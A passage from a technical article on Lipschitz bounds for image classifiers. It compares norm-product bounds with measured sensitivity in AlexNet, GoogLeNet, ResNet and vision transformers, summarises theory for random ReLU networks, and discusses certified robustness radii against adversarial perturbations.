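| Module 9 | 2.86, 7.04 | 20.1 | 9.7×10¹² |

The product passes AlexNet's 2,511 in the second module. After that, each module adds a little more than one order of magnitude.

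The geometric mean of GoogLeNet's constants is about 4.2 per layer, against 4.8 for AlexNet. Five layers at GoogLeNet's average would give a bound of only about 1,200, but ten more would multiply that bound by 1.5 million. The difference between the networks is larger without their first layers, whose constants depend on the units of the input. The mean is then 4.1 for GoogLeNet and 9.9 for AlexNet.

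As with AlexNet, the printed figure is not quite a proven upper bound, because it omits overlapping max pooling. GoogLeNet has four such pooling steps between its convolutional stages, and including them raises the product to 1.5×10¹⁴. The pooling branch inside each module has a stride of 1 and can triple a distance. Six of the nine reduction layers have constants below 3, so those constants cannot include this step, and the paper does not specify whether the constants for the larger convolutions do. The first layer has a stride of 2, and its constant may be half the correct value if the calculation used the faulty formula for strided layers. These corrections are small compared with the effect of depth.

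### Measured ratios, with and without ReLUs

Zou and colleagues also drew a million random pairs of photographs for GoogLeNet. The largest ratio of feature distance to image distance was 0.0484. For two photographs in this sample at a typical distance of about 31,000, the features are therefore at most about 1,500 apart. The computed bound allows a distance of 3×10¹⁷.

The bound is thus 2×10¹⁴ times the measured ratio, compared with about 340,000 times for AlexNet. Spread evenly over the layers, this is a factor of 4.8 for each of GoogLeNet's 21 layers and 12.8 for each of AlexNet's five. GoogLeNet's bound is less loose per layer but looser overall because the factor compounds over more layers.

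Replacing every ReLU with the identity raised GoogLeNet's largest ratio by a factor of about 23,000, to 1,100. In AlexNet the same change raised it by a factor of about 12. The increase per layer is almost the same in both networks, a factor of 1.61 in GoogLeNet and 1.65 in AlexNet. This suggests that the ReLUs shrink differences between photographs by a similar proportion at each layer, and that the shrinkage compounds with depth just as the layer norms do. The norm-product bound includes the norms but not this shrinkage. With only two networks to compare, however, the agreement may be partly luck, especially since some routes through GoogLeNet cross only 12 convolutions.

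Even without ReLUs, the bound is 9×10⁹ times the measured ratio, so most of the gap, in orders of magnitude, must have causes other than the ReLUs. One is the mismatch between successive layers, and another is that photographs do not differ in the direction the network amplifies most.

Random pairs cannot show how much the ReLUs reduce the Lipschitz constant. For example, a unit might compute max(0, x − 200) for a pixel value x between 0 and 255. If all the sampled pixels are below 200, the measured ratio is 0 with the ReLU and 1 without it, but the Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases because the unit's slope is 1 above 200. A ReLU can even make a network more sensitive, as when it prevents one filter from cancelling the output of another. The network without ReLUs was also never trained. Its ratio of 1,100 may reflect signals that the ReLUs blocked throughout training, so nothing kept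 them small.

Pair ratios also cannot be converted to local constants by a fixed factor. The largest local constant was about 200 times the largest pair ratio for AlexNet, but 1.4 to 2.2 times for the small network of Khromov and Singh, depending on how long it had trained.

### The missing local constants

The journal version's introduction states that for "practical CNN's such as the AlexNet and the GoogleNet" the computed bounds are about three orders of magnitude above the local ones. Zou and colleagues report local constants only for AlexNet, where a computed bound of 2,511 and a local constant of 1.44 support the statement. For the statement to hold for GoogLeNet, some photograph would need a local constant of about 10¹⁰, which means that changing the image by one brightness level in total could move the features by about ten billion.

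That is very hard to reconcile with a measured ratio of 0.0484. If GoogLeNet's local constants exceeded its pair ratio by the same factor of 200 as AlexNet's, the largest would be about 10, and the bound would be about twelve orders of magnitude larger. This is a guess based on one other network, but it is more plausible than 10¹⁰.

### Residual networks

Khromov and Singh tested the effect of depth more directly. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on the same small dataset. For each network they computed the norm-product upper bound and the largest local constant at the training points, which is a lower bound. From two hidden layers upwards, both grew roughly as a power of the depth. The fitted exponents were 3.33 for the upper bound and 2.03 for the lower, so doubling the depth multiplied the upper bound by about 10 and the lower by about 4.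 Before training, the lower bound fell as layers were added, while the upper bound rose slightly. The fits cover only four depths, too few to tell a power law from the exponential growth expected if each new layer had the same norm.

The same effect appears on a larger scale in ResNet50, whose two estimates are about 40 orders of magnitude apart after training. The upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. A factor of 49 for each of the 16 blocks with skip connections is enough to produce this, so no individual layer has to be extreme. For example, a block whose branch has three layers of norm 3.6 has a factor of 1 + 3.6³ ≈ 48. The calculation assumes that max pooling never increases distances, which is wrong for ResNet50's one overlapping pooling step, but a missing factor of 2 is negligible at this scale.

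Training widened the gap between ResNet50's upper bound and its lower estimate. The fitted trends imply that over the last third of the 90 training epochs (passes through the data), the upper bound grew about 19-fold and the lower estimate by about a fifth. The lower estimate grew as the 0.49th power of the number of epochs, close to the exponent of 0.46 for a network with one hidden layer. The upper bound's exponent was 7.32, compared with 0.59 for the shallower network. The datasets and training schedules differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if many layer norms each grew a little and multiplying them together compounded the growth.

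The true constant cannot be computed in practice. Luo and colleagues note that even approximating it is infeasible under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The available evidence comes from searching for larger local constants and seeing how much they raise the lower estimate.

Khromov and Singh did this for ResNet18 with samples of different sizes. The largest local constant averaged 221 in random samples of 50,000 photographs and 262 in samples of 400,000. Their error percentages imply a maximum of about 279 over all of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training photographs. The full set is 24 times larger than the smallest samples, but its maximum is only about a quarter higher. Because they describe the upper bound as tens of orders of magnitude higher, this slow growth makes it unlikely that ordinary photographs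 have local constants near the bound, though an image that no camera would produce could still be far more sensitive.

ResNet18's value of 279 and AlexNet's 1.44 are measured on different input scales. Khromov and Singh describe a standard preprocessing step for ResNet50 that makes one unit of input equal to about 57 brightness levels. If ResNet18 had the same preprocessing, its largest local constant would be about 5 on AlexNet's scale. Only the order of magnitude is comparable, because the outputs also differ, with ResNet18's being class scores. On that rough comparison, ResNet18 is only slightly more sensitive than AlexNet, although it has more than three times as many layers.

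### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its main operation, self-attention, applies a linear map to the tokens and replaces each one with a weighted average of all the results. Because the weights depend on products between tokens, standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

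Three one-number tokens, x, r and −r, are enough to show the problem. The new value of the first token is a weighted average of all three, where each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its product with x. At x = 0 the weights are equal, the average is 0, and its derivative with respect to x is (1 + 2r²)/3. This derivative is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100, and it grows without limit as r increases.

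Khromov and Singh therefore computed only lower estimates for a 12-layer vision transformer, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. An upper bound does exist if the tokens are bounded. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) uses such a result to bound self-attention and the other parts of a vision transformer one at a time.

Bounds for single components can be close to measured values. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. In experiments that perturbed the scores inside three vision transformers, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all layers, tokens and images stayed below 1/2. But tight constants for the parts do not make their product tight, for the same reason that exact layer norms did not give a tight bound for GoogLeNet.

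The largest bound comes from a language model. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention and skip connections so that a global bound exists, and limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. They bounded each component separately, then added or multiplied the results. Their 145-million-parameter model predicted 39.4% of next tokens correctly, matching the accuracy of an ordinary model, but only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

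The largest number inside the model while it processed 393,000 tokens of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This measures the size of signals rather than the distance between two outputs, so it is not a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant. It does suggest that signals in the model are amplified far less than the bound permits.

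## Random inputs and random weights

The features that AlexNet and GoogLeNet compute for ordinary photographs change far less than the networks' bounds allow, because a bound must cover the worst pair of inputs. Probability theory can describe typical cases instead. Zou and colleagues used it to study what the squared bound L implies for random inputs, and other researchers have since estimated the Lipschitz constants of networks with random weights.

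### Stationary signals

A random signal is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position, as in a steady hiss or a uniform texture. Such a signal never dies out, so its total energy is infinite and the linear program's bound on energies does not apply directly. Its expected squared value at one position is finite, however. For two stationary signals X and Y and a network Φ without dilation (compression of a signal), Zou and colleagues prove that

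E‖Φ(X) − Φ(Y)‖² ≤ L · E|X − Y|²,

where E stands for the expected value and the left side adds up the squared differences of all features at one position.

The proof replaces energy with the power spectrum, which shows how a signal's expected squared value is divided among frequencies. Let Z be the difference between two signals that enter a layer, and S(ω) its power spectrum. A filter g multiplies S(ω) by |ĝ(ω)|², so the outputs of several filters have a total expected square of

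∫ S(ω) · Σ|ĝ_j(ω)|² dω.

This is at most E|Z|² times the Bessel bound, which is the largest value of the sum. The activation function then acts on each position separately. It cannot increase a difference, and it keeps the signals stationary. Every layer therefore satisfies the same inequalities as before, and the linear program gives the same L.

Randomness does not make L smaller, because a random signal can have all its power at the frequency that the network amplifies most. An alternating signal with a random sign does this for the filter (1, −1).

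The theorem also requires X − Y to be stationary, a condition its statement omits. The proof uses the power spectrum of X − Y, which otherwise does not exist. Let θ be a random angle, uniform between 0 and 2π, and take X(t) = cos(t + θ) and Y(t) = cos(t − θ). Each is stationary, but their difference, −2 sin(t) sin(θ), is not, because it is always zero at t = 0. A network that only delays its input by π/2 has L = 1, yet its outputs at t = 0 differ by 2 sin(θ), which has an expected square of 2. The theorem holds if X and Y are jointly stationary, for example if Y is X plus independent stationary noise.

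Zou and colleagues exclude dilation because it can destroy stationarity when a network merges channels. Compressing cos(t + θ) by a factor of 3 gives cos(3t + θ), which is still stationary. The sum of the two is

cos(t + θ) + cos(3t + θ) = 2 cos(2t + θ) cos(t).

At t = 0 this equals 2 cos(θ), but at t = π/2 it is zero for every θ. Since the framework uses dilation to describe strides and pooling, the theorem does not cover AlexNet or GoogLeNet. The exclusion is stricter than necessary, because the sum stays stationary if all merged channels have the same dilation. Allowing that case would require removing the reduction for skipped samples from the Bessel bounds, since compressing a stationary signal does not lower its expected square.

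### Gaussian inputs

Zou and colleagues also consider random inputs of finite energy with a Gaussian distribution. Let Y = Φ(X) be the features of such an input and M the median distance between Y and its mean. Then

P( | ‖Y − E(Y)‖ − M | > t ) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ²L)),

where σ measures the spread of the input. The features therefore lie mostly in a shell around their mean, and the shell is thin if L is small. The reason is that the distance from the features to any fixed point changes at most √L times as fast as the input, and a function of a Gaussian variable that changes slowly is rarely far from its median.

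With σ = 1 and t = 10, the right-hand side is 2×10⁻²² for L = 1 but 0.61 for L = 100. For AlexNet, the printed factor for distances is 2,511, so L, its square, is about 6.3 million and the right-hand side is 0.99999. It falls below 1% only when t reaches about 7,600. For comparison, the features of two typical photographs would be about 230 apart at the largest measured ratio.

In these numbers, σ is the standard deviation of each entry of the input. This agrees with the standard result, which Daniely and Mehalel quote in their proof, that the length of a vector with independent Gaussian entries differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)). If the entries have different standard deviations or are correlated, σ is the largest standard deviation of the input along any direction.

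Zou and colleagues instead define σ as sup (E‖X‖²)^(1/2), the total spread over all directions. For an AlexNet input whose 154,587 entries each have standard deviation 1, this total is 393. Their formula contains no variable for the supremum to range over, so they probably meant the supremum over directions.

The inequality still holds with the larger σ, but it no longer implies that the shell is thin. The expected squared distance of the features from their mean is at most σ²L, so M is at most about 1.4σ√L. The right-hand side falls below 1% only when t exceeds 3.03σ√L, which is more than twice that limit. With the standard definition, the inequality is informative. If a network returns its input unchanged, the features in this example lie about 393 from their mean, and at least 99% of them are within about 3 of the median distance.

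### Separating two classes of digits

If the mean features of two classes are far apart, Zou and colleagues argue, the features form separate clusters. A thin shell does not establish this, since its radius can be larger than the distance between the means. But the same concentration result also applies to the position of the features along the line through the two means. Model each class as Gaussian white noise that passes through a linear map, receives a fixed offset and then enters the network. Let L₁ and L₂ be the squared bounds for the whole path from the noise to the features, and D the distance between the mean features. A threshold halfway between the means then misclassifies an input from class c with probability at most

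exp(−D² / (8L_c)).

Zou and colleagues define a score, the Lipschitz discriminant, that contains nearly the same ratio:

S̃ = D² / (L₁ + L₂).

Since each L_c is at most L₁ + L₂, the error in this model is at most exp(−S̃/8), which is below 1% when S̃ exceeds 37. Shrinking a network's output does not by itself improve its score. Halving all the features, for example, divides D² and both bounds by 4, which leaves S̃ unchanged.

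Their motivation is linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. They also compute the ordinary discriminant, which divides D² by the total variance of the features in the two classes. For a linear map A applied to white noise, the total variance is the sum of the squared singular values of A, while the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest of them, so the two denominators can differ by a factor as large as the number of dimensions.

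The experiment used images of the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Zou and colleagues built convolutional networks with three or four layers, drew the weights at random from either a normal or a uniform distribution, and left the networks untrained. They then used each network's features to train a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and plotted its error rate against both discriminants. The error tended to fall as either discriminant rose, and the trend was clearer with four layers.

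This is evidence that the ratio of separation to sensitivity is related to accuracy on unperturbed images. It covers only one pair of digits, and the digits are not Gaussian, so the error bound above does not apply to them. The experiment used only unperturbed images, so it did not test adversarial robustness. A classifier can label nearly every unperturbed image correctly even if many of them lie very close to its decision boundary. Zou and colleagues suggest using either discriminant as a penalty in training, but leave open how to do so, since the weights affect both the numerator and the denominator.

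### A single random layer

At the end of their paper, Zou and colleagues hoped that random models of the filters and activation functions might eventually give the distribution of Lipschitz constants. They expected that one could estimate the largest singular value from assumptions about the filter entries.

For a single convolutional layer with Gaussian weights, Daniely and Mehalel provide such an estimate by proving that the singular values lie in a fixed range with high probability. With d input channels, the input at each frequency has at most 2d dimensions, few enough for standard results on random matrices to work well. The probability that a singular value at a given frequency falls outside the range is at most 0.01 divided by the number of positions in the image. Summed over all frequencies, this gives at most a 1% chance that any singular value falls outside the range. The proof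 requires the number of input channels to exceed the number of output channels by a constant factor, and the number of channels to grow at least logarithmically with the number of positions.

### Random ReLU networks

For whole networks, the most precise results concern fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, H hidden layers of N units each, and one output. The weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation √(2/N) in the hidden layers and 1 in the last. Without biases, a hidden layer then preserves the energy of a fixed input on average, because the weights double it and the ReLU removes half.

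In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of a random network with one hidden layer is of order √d, regardless of width. For deeper networks, their lower bound was also of order √d, but their upper bound contained the factor (3√2)^H, which is about 1.9 million for ten hidden layers. In *Near-optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), Dirksen, Finke and colleagues reduced the gap between the bounds to a factor at most linear in depth and logarithmic in width.

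Their revision of October 2026, *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closes the gap for networks without biases. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed multiples of

√(d · ln(eH)),

provided that N is at least a constant times d · H⁶ · ln(eH). The width affects only this condition, not the result. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the expression by only 2.4. If one measures input changes by the largest change to any entry instead of by Euclidean distance, the order becomes d · √ln(eH).

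The factor √d depends on how the weights are scaled. In He initialisation, a common way to set the weights before training, the weights' standard deviation depends on the number of inputs to a layer instead of the number of outputs. Geuchen and colleagues note that this divides all their bounds by √d. The constant is then of order √ln(eH), however many inputs the network has.

### Comparison with the norm-product bound

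In a wide random network of the kind that Dirksen and colleagues study, the first layer has an operator norm of about √2, each later hidden layer about 2√2, and the last layer about √N. The norm-product bound is therefore about

√2 · (2√2)^(H−1) · √N.

At a fixed width, increasing the number of hidden layers from 1 to 100 multiplies this bound by about 5×10⁴⁴. The bound also grows with the square root of the width, while the true constant does not grow with width.

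As in AlexNet, the hidden layers contribute so little to the true constant because of mismatched directions and inactive units. The factor √N disappears because, near a given input, the signals that reach the last layer can vary in only d directions. The last layer is a random vector of length about √N, but its component along those directions has length only about √d.

The local Lipschitz constant at any fixed nonzero input is of order √d. The global constant is larger by a factor of order √ln(eH) because it is the largest local value over all inputs. Different inputs activate different units, which gives roughly e^(d · ln(eH)) distinguishable cases, up to a constant in the exponent. The largest of e^k independent standard normal numbers is about √(2k), which leads to a global constant of order √(d · ln(eH)). The local constant at a single input is therefore a good estimate of the global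 one in these networks.

The proof of the upper bound makes this argument rigorous by covering the set of cases with a finite grid. For the lower bound, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested comparing the outputs at pairs of points about 1/H apart, and drafted a proof that the researchers checked and rewrote. The proof shows that enough of these comparisons give clearly different results to make the logarithm unavoidable.

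The averaged-Jacobian model for AlexNet treats the active units as independent of one another. Dirksen and colleagues support this assumption by showing that, for a random network with symmetric biases or none, the gradient at a fixed input behaves as if independent fair coin flips decided which units are active. In the trained AlexNet, however, fewer than half the units in each layer were active on average.

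Geuchen and colleagues also prove that removing the ReLUs, as Zou and colleagues did in their measurements, at most doubles the Lipschitz constant of any network with one hidden layer, random or not. Far enough along a straight line in one direction, the active units are those whose input increases in that direction. Far enough the other way, the remaining units are active. The slopes at the two ends add up to the slope of the network without ReLUs, so at least one is half that slope or more. The result fails for deeper networks, where a later ReLU can block the signal completely.

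### Limits of the theory

The width condition requires at least 330 million units per layer for a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden layers. The upper bound alone requires about 11 million, and the constants in the theorems may raise both figures. A lower bound of order √d requires only about 330 units per layer, times a constant.

With biases, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound rises to the order of √d · (√H + √ln N) for common random biases such as Gaussian ones. The true growth with depth could then be anywhere between √ln(eH) and √H.

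No comparable formula exists for convolutional ReLU networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers such networks when the number of layers is fixed, but it proves that small harmful perturbations exist and does not show how large the Lipschitz constant can be. Even for fully connected networks, the theorems give only the constant's order of magnitude with high probability, not the full distribution Zou and colleagues hoped for.

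Training changes the weights, and the theory covers this only in the special case of lazy training, where the weights of a very wide network stay close to their initial values. In *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) prove that, for smooth activation functions, the local Lipschitz constant does not grow with width before or during lazy training. According to Dirksen and colleagues, the bound still grows exponentially with depth.

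Khromov and Singh trained small fully connected networks in the ordinary way and found that the largest local Lipschitz constant grew with depth, and showed a trend with width, only after training. These networks are far too narrow for the theorem on random ReLU networks to apply. Khromov and Singh attribute the change to the features that a network learns, and conclude that studying networks only at initialisation is not enough.

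## What a bound guarantees about a label, and AlexNet under perturbation

Users of a classifier usually want to know whether its label can change, not just how far its outputs can move. The label changes only when another class's score overtakes the winning score, so the answer depends on both the Lipschitz bound and the margin, which is the winning score minus the highest other score.

### The certified radius

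Suppose the class scores together have Lipschitz constant c, and a perturbation of length r changes the winning score by a and the score of some other class by b. The difference between these two scores then changes by at most |a| + |b|, and

|a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · c · r.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a and b are two entries of the change in the score vector, and that change has length at most c · r. The other class cannot overtake the winner as long as √2 · c · r is smaller than the margin, so no perturbation shorter than

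margin / (√2 · c)

can change the label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this formula for the certified radius. Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can replace c, and a loose one only makes the radius smaller. The scores are those before the final softmax, which turns them into probabilities without changing their order.

The factor √2 cannot be smaller in general. For example, a classifier of a single number x with the two scores x/√2 and −x/√2 has Lipschitz constant 1. At a positive x the margin is √2 · x, so the certified radius is x, exactly the distance to the point where the label changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other measures of distance. The factor is 2 when changes to both images and scores are measured by the largest change to any entry instead of by Euclidean length.

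Doubling all the scores doubles both the margin and c, so the radius doesn't change. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that mislabels an image with high confidence may be certified to mislabel every nearby image too.

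### A margin of 5

With a margin of 5, the softmax makes the winning class e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the runner-up. If c is 1, the certified radius is 5/√2 ≈ 3.5. On a scale of 0 to 255, changing any 12 of the numbers in an image by one brightness level each moves the image a distance of √12 ≈ 3.46, so the label would stay the same.

If c is 2,510, the value computed for AlexNet, the radius is 0.0014. Image files usually store whole brightness levels, so two different images are at least 1 apart, and a radius of 0.0014 contains only the original image. Even a radius of 1 would require a margin of 3,550.

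These numbers illustrate the formula but do not certify AlexNet, because the value of 2,510 omits the overlapping pooling and the fully connected layers that compute the scores. Including all three pooling steps, and fully connected layers with the norms that Szegedy and colleagues list for their copy of AlexNet, would raise the constant to about a million and reduce the radius to about 0.0000035.

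### Moving photographs in the most sensitive direction

Zou and colleagues also perturbed each of 50 photographs in the direction that its local matrix stretches most, and looked for the smallest distance at which AlexNet's label changed. In one example, the label changed from king snake to loggerhead turtle.

The distances were on the order of 1,000, or about 1% of the length of the image vector. A distance of 1,000 spread evenly over the 154,587 numbers in an image changes each number by about 2.5 brightness levels.

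For comparison, they moved each photograph in 1,000 random directions, by the same distance and by somewhat different ones. Most random directions left the label unchanged. Random directions are a weak baseline, because in so many dimensions a random step hardly moves along any particular direction. The comparison also favoured the sensitive direction, because moving each photograph the chosen distance in that direction was already known to change the label.

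Beyond a distance of 1,000, the features moved far less per unit of distance than the local Lipschitz constant at the photograph suggests. Zou and colleagues were surprised that the direction still worked so well at those distances.

Shorter perturbations can change AlexNet's labels. When Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet label photographs as ostriches, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, on a scale of 0 to 1. For images the size of those used by Zou and colleagues, that is a distance of about 650 on the 0 to 255 scale. The distance was this short even though the attack had to produce one particular wrong label.

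An attack that accepts any wrong label needs a much smaller perturbation. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced a method that treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary in this linear model, and repeats until the label changes. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used this method to attack a copy of AlexNet on 16,500 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of 825 classes. The average perturbation was on the order of 0.1% of the image's length. That length is at most about 100,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the average perturbation was roughly 100 or less.

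DeepFool probably needs shorter steps because it searches for a change of label. The direction used by Zou and colleagues moves the features as far as possible, but much of that movement may have little effect on the output of the dense layers. Suppose a network's first feature is three times its first input, its second feature equals its second input, and the label depends only on the second feature. The features are then most sensitive to the first input, but changing that input never changes the label. DeepFool also recomputes its direction after every step, which matters when the local matrix changes quickly.

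### Between the certified and the observed distance

An attack gives an upper limit on the shortest distance at which a label changes, and a certificate gives a lower limit. For AlexNet with a margin of 5, the certificate gives 0.0014 and the attack gives roughly 100, a difference of a factor of about 70,000. The comparison is rough because the margin is invented, the Lipschitz constant omits several layers, and the two figures come from different copies of the network.

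Tsuzuku and colleagues measured such a gap properly for a small convolutional network that classifies 28×28-pixel images. They divided it into three ratios, with these median or typical estimates for a network trained in the ordinary way:

- The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39.9 times the global constant.
- The global constant was 1.13 times the local constant around an image.
- The shortest perturbation that DeepFool found was 1.82 times the radius that the local constant implies.

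Together these three ratios make a factor of about 82, which agrees with the ratio of the median distances, 0.012 for the certified radius and 0.97 for DeepFool. The division into three parts is less certain than the total, because the global and local constants are only the largest gradients found in a search. If the true constants are larger, the upper bound is tighter than the first ratio indicates.

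In the small network, most of the gap comes from the upper bound. The same is probably true of AlexNet, where the computed constant is about 1,740 times the largest local constant of 1.44. Even an exact local constant would have left a gap of a factor of 1.82 in the small network, because the scores need not change at the fastest local rate all the way to the boundary.

### Why a sampled constant cannot certify a label

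Most of the gap comes from the upper bound, but a measured ratio cannot safely replace that bound in the formula. The measured ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the radius computed from it can be too large for a valid certificate. For AlexNet, the largest ratio between pairs of photographs was 0.0073, which with a margin of 5 gives a radius of about 480. DeepFool typically changes AlexNet's labels at less than a quarter of that distance.

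The local constant at a photograph has the same defect, even when the calculation is exact. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove what a local certificate requires. For two classes, let K(R) be the largest local constant of the difference between their scores anywhere within distance R of the image. No perturbation shorter than

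min(R, margin / K(R))

changes the label. The proof follows the straight line from the image to the perturbed image. Along it, the difference between the scores falls by at most K(R) per unit of distance, so it stays positive until the perturbation has length margin / K(R). The radius cannot exceed R, because K(R) contains no information about what happens further away. One may choose whichever R gives the largest radius, and with more than two classes the smallest radius over all competing classes applies.

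Suppose the margin is 5 at the image, and in the worst direction it falls at a rate of 1 for the first unit of distance and at a rate of 100 after that. In all other directions it falls more slowly. The label then changes at a distance of 1.04. The local constant at the image is 1, and dividing the margin by it would give a radius of 5, which is too large. The theorem with R = 1 gives min(1, 5/1) = 1, which is correct and almost exact. The global constant of 100 also gives a correct radius, but only 0.05.

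Local certificates can therefore be much better than global ones, but they require a proven upper bound on K(R). Hein and Andriushchenko proved such bounds for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, another type of classifier. Their local bounds on the constant were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. They note that the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers. For AlexNet, the local matrix at a photograph gives K(R) only at R = 0.

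*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, proves a guarantee of the same kind and then estimates the local constant from sampled gradients. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexamples use gradient masking, where the gradients around an image are uninformative although a small perturbation can still change the label. In an extreme case, a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Its scores are constant between the rounding thresholds, so almost every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated radius is infinite. But a tiny change to a pixel near a threshold can move it to the next level and change the label.

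*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients by using the scores before the softmax, and that it is likely to escape a region with masked gradients because it samples many perturbed images. The paper treats layers such as rounding as a separate problem. These features may make CLEVER a better estimate, but they do not answer Goodfellow's objection, because a certificate has to hold for every perturbation, not just those that sampling is likely to find.

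### Large norms in robust networks

Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist. Many later researchers still tried to make networks more robust by reducing the norms of their layers.

The argument that large layer norms make a network less robust has three steps: large layer norms give the network a large Lipschitz constant, a large Lipschitz constant means large local constants near real images, and large local constants let small perturbations change the label. Liang and Huang (2020) show in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* that each of the first two steps can fail.

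Their counterexample to the first step is a network with diagonal weight matrices. One layer multiplies its first input by 1,000 and its second by 0, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1,000. Each layer has norm 1,000, so the norm product is a million, but the output is always zero, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. A network with constant output is useless as a classifier, but if both layers also pass on a third input unchanged, the network returns that input after a ReLU. Its Lipschitz constant is then 1, and the norm product is still a million. This is an extreme form of the mismatch between layers that makes AlexNet's bound loose.

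The second step fails because a function can be steep where there are no images. Liang and Huang assume that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and prove that some network then classifies every image correctly under all perturbations up to length ε. Their target function is constant within ε of each class. These regions do not touch, so the function is continuous on them, and a standard theorem provides a network that approximates it closely enough. Liang and Huang then add two more regions far from all the images and require the network's output to differ by at least 1 between them. Moving these two regions closer together makes the slope between them arbitrarily large without changing any label near an image.

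In this construction the steep part lies outside the range of valid pixel values, so computing the Lipschitz constant over valid images only would exclude it. But the same steep part could lie among valid images that look like noise, or in the gap between two classes. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes, so its global Lipschitz constant is large. Both arguments concern what networks can compute and don't show that training finds such a network.

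Liang and Huang therefore also ran experiments on CIFAR-10. They trained four convolutional networks with four ways of reducing layer norms, each at four strengths, and attacked them with AutoAttack. They limited the attack to changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, because every network's accuracy was close to zero at 4/255. The table shows the percentage of test images the networks classified correctly under attack.

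| Network | Norms not reduced | Strongest reduction, four methods | Best of all 16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 48.8 to 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 20.0 to 35.2 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 to 33.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.2 to 29.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest reduction made every network less robust, whichever method Liang and Huang used. Milder reductions made three of the four networks slightly more robust. In a second experiment, they trained the same networks on adversarial examples with three different methods. These networks were much more robust, but their layer norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks.

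These results are good evidence that layer norms do not predict how well a network resists attacks, but weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant, which Liang and Huang did not measure. Their methods restricted the convolutional and fully connected layers, but ResNet-18 also contains batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and, as Tsuzuku and colleagues observe, can cancel such restrictions. The network as a whole may therefore have amplified signals as much as before. Smaller norms may also have reduced the margins, and robustness depends on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant.

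### A small bound is still sufficient

None of this affects the certified radius. If the proven bound is small compared with the margin, no perturbation within the radius changes the label, however the network computes its scores. Brau and colleagues distinguish a robust classifier, whose labels are hard to change, from a certifiable one, for which a computation can prove this. A network trained on adversarial examples may be robust and still have layer norms too large for their product to give a useful bound. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its certified radii may be tiny.

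Liang and Huang also argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits what a network can compute. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches a magnitude of 4, so no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits it well. Their argument holds when the output value itself matters, but a classifier's label depends only on the order of its scores. Dividing all the scores by 4 divides the Lipschitz constant by 4 without changing any label. A limit on the constant therefore restricts how large the margins can be, but not which labels the network can assign.

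*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that this restriction leaves room for a robust classifier whenever the classes are well separated. Suppose examples from two classes are always at least s apart. One suitable score for an image is

(distance to the nearest example of class B − distance to the nearest example of class A) / s,

with a positive score meaning class A. Each distance changes by at most as much as the image moves, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/s. At an example of class A it is at least 1, and at an example of class B at most −1. No perturbation shorter than s/2 can therefore change the sign at any example, and no classifier could guarantee a larger radius for two examples exactly s apart.

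This score is not a trained network, and it does not guarantee any accuracy on new images. According to the same paper, the difficulty comes from current training methods. Networks trained for a small Lipschitz constant had similarly small certified radii on training images and new ones, and using larger networks or training them longer hardly helped. This is a sign of underfitting, meaning that training had not found the robust classifiers that the theorem allows.

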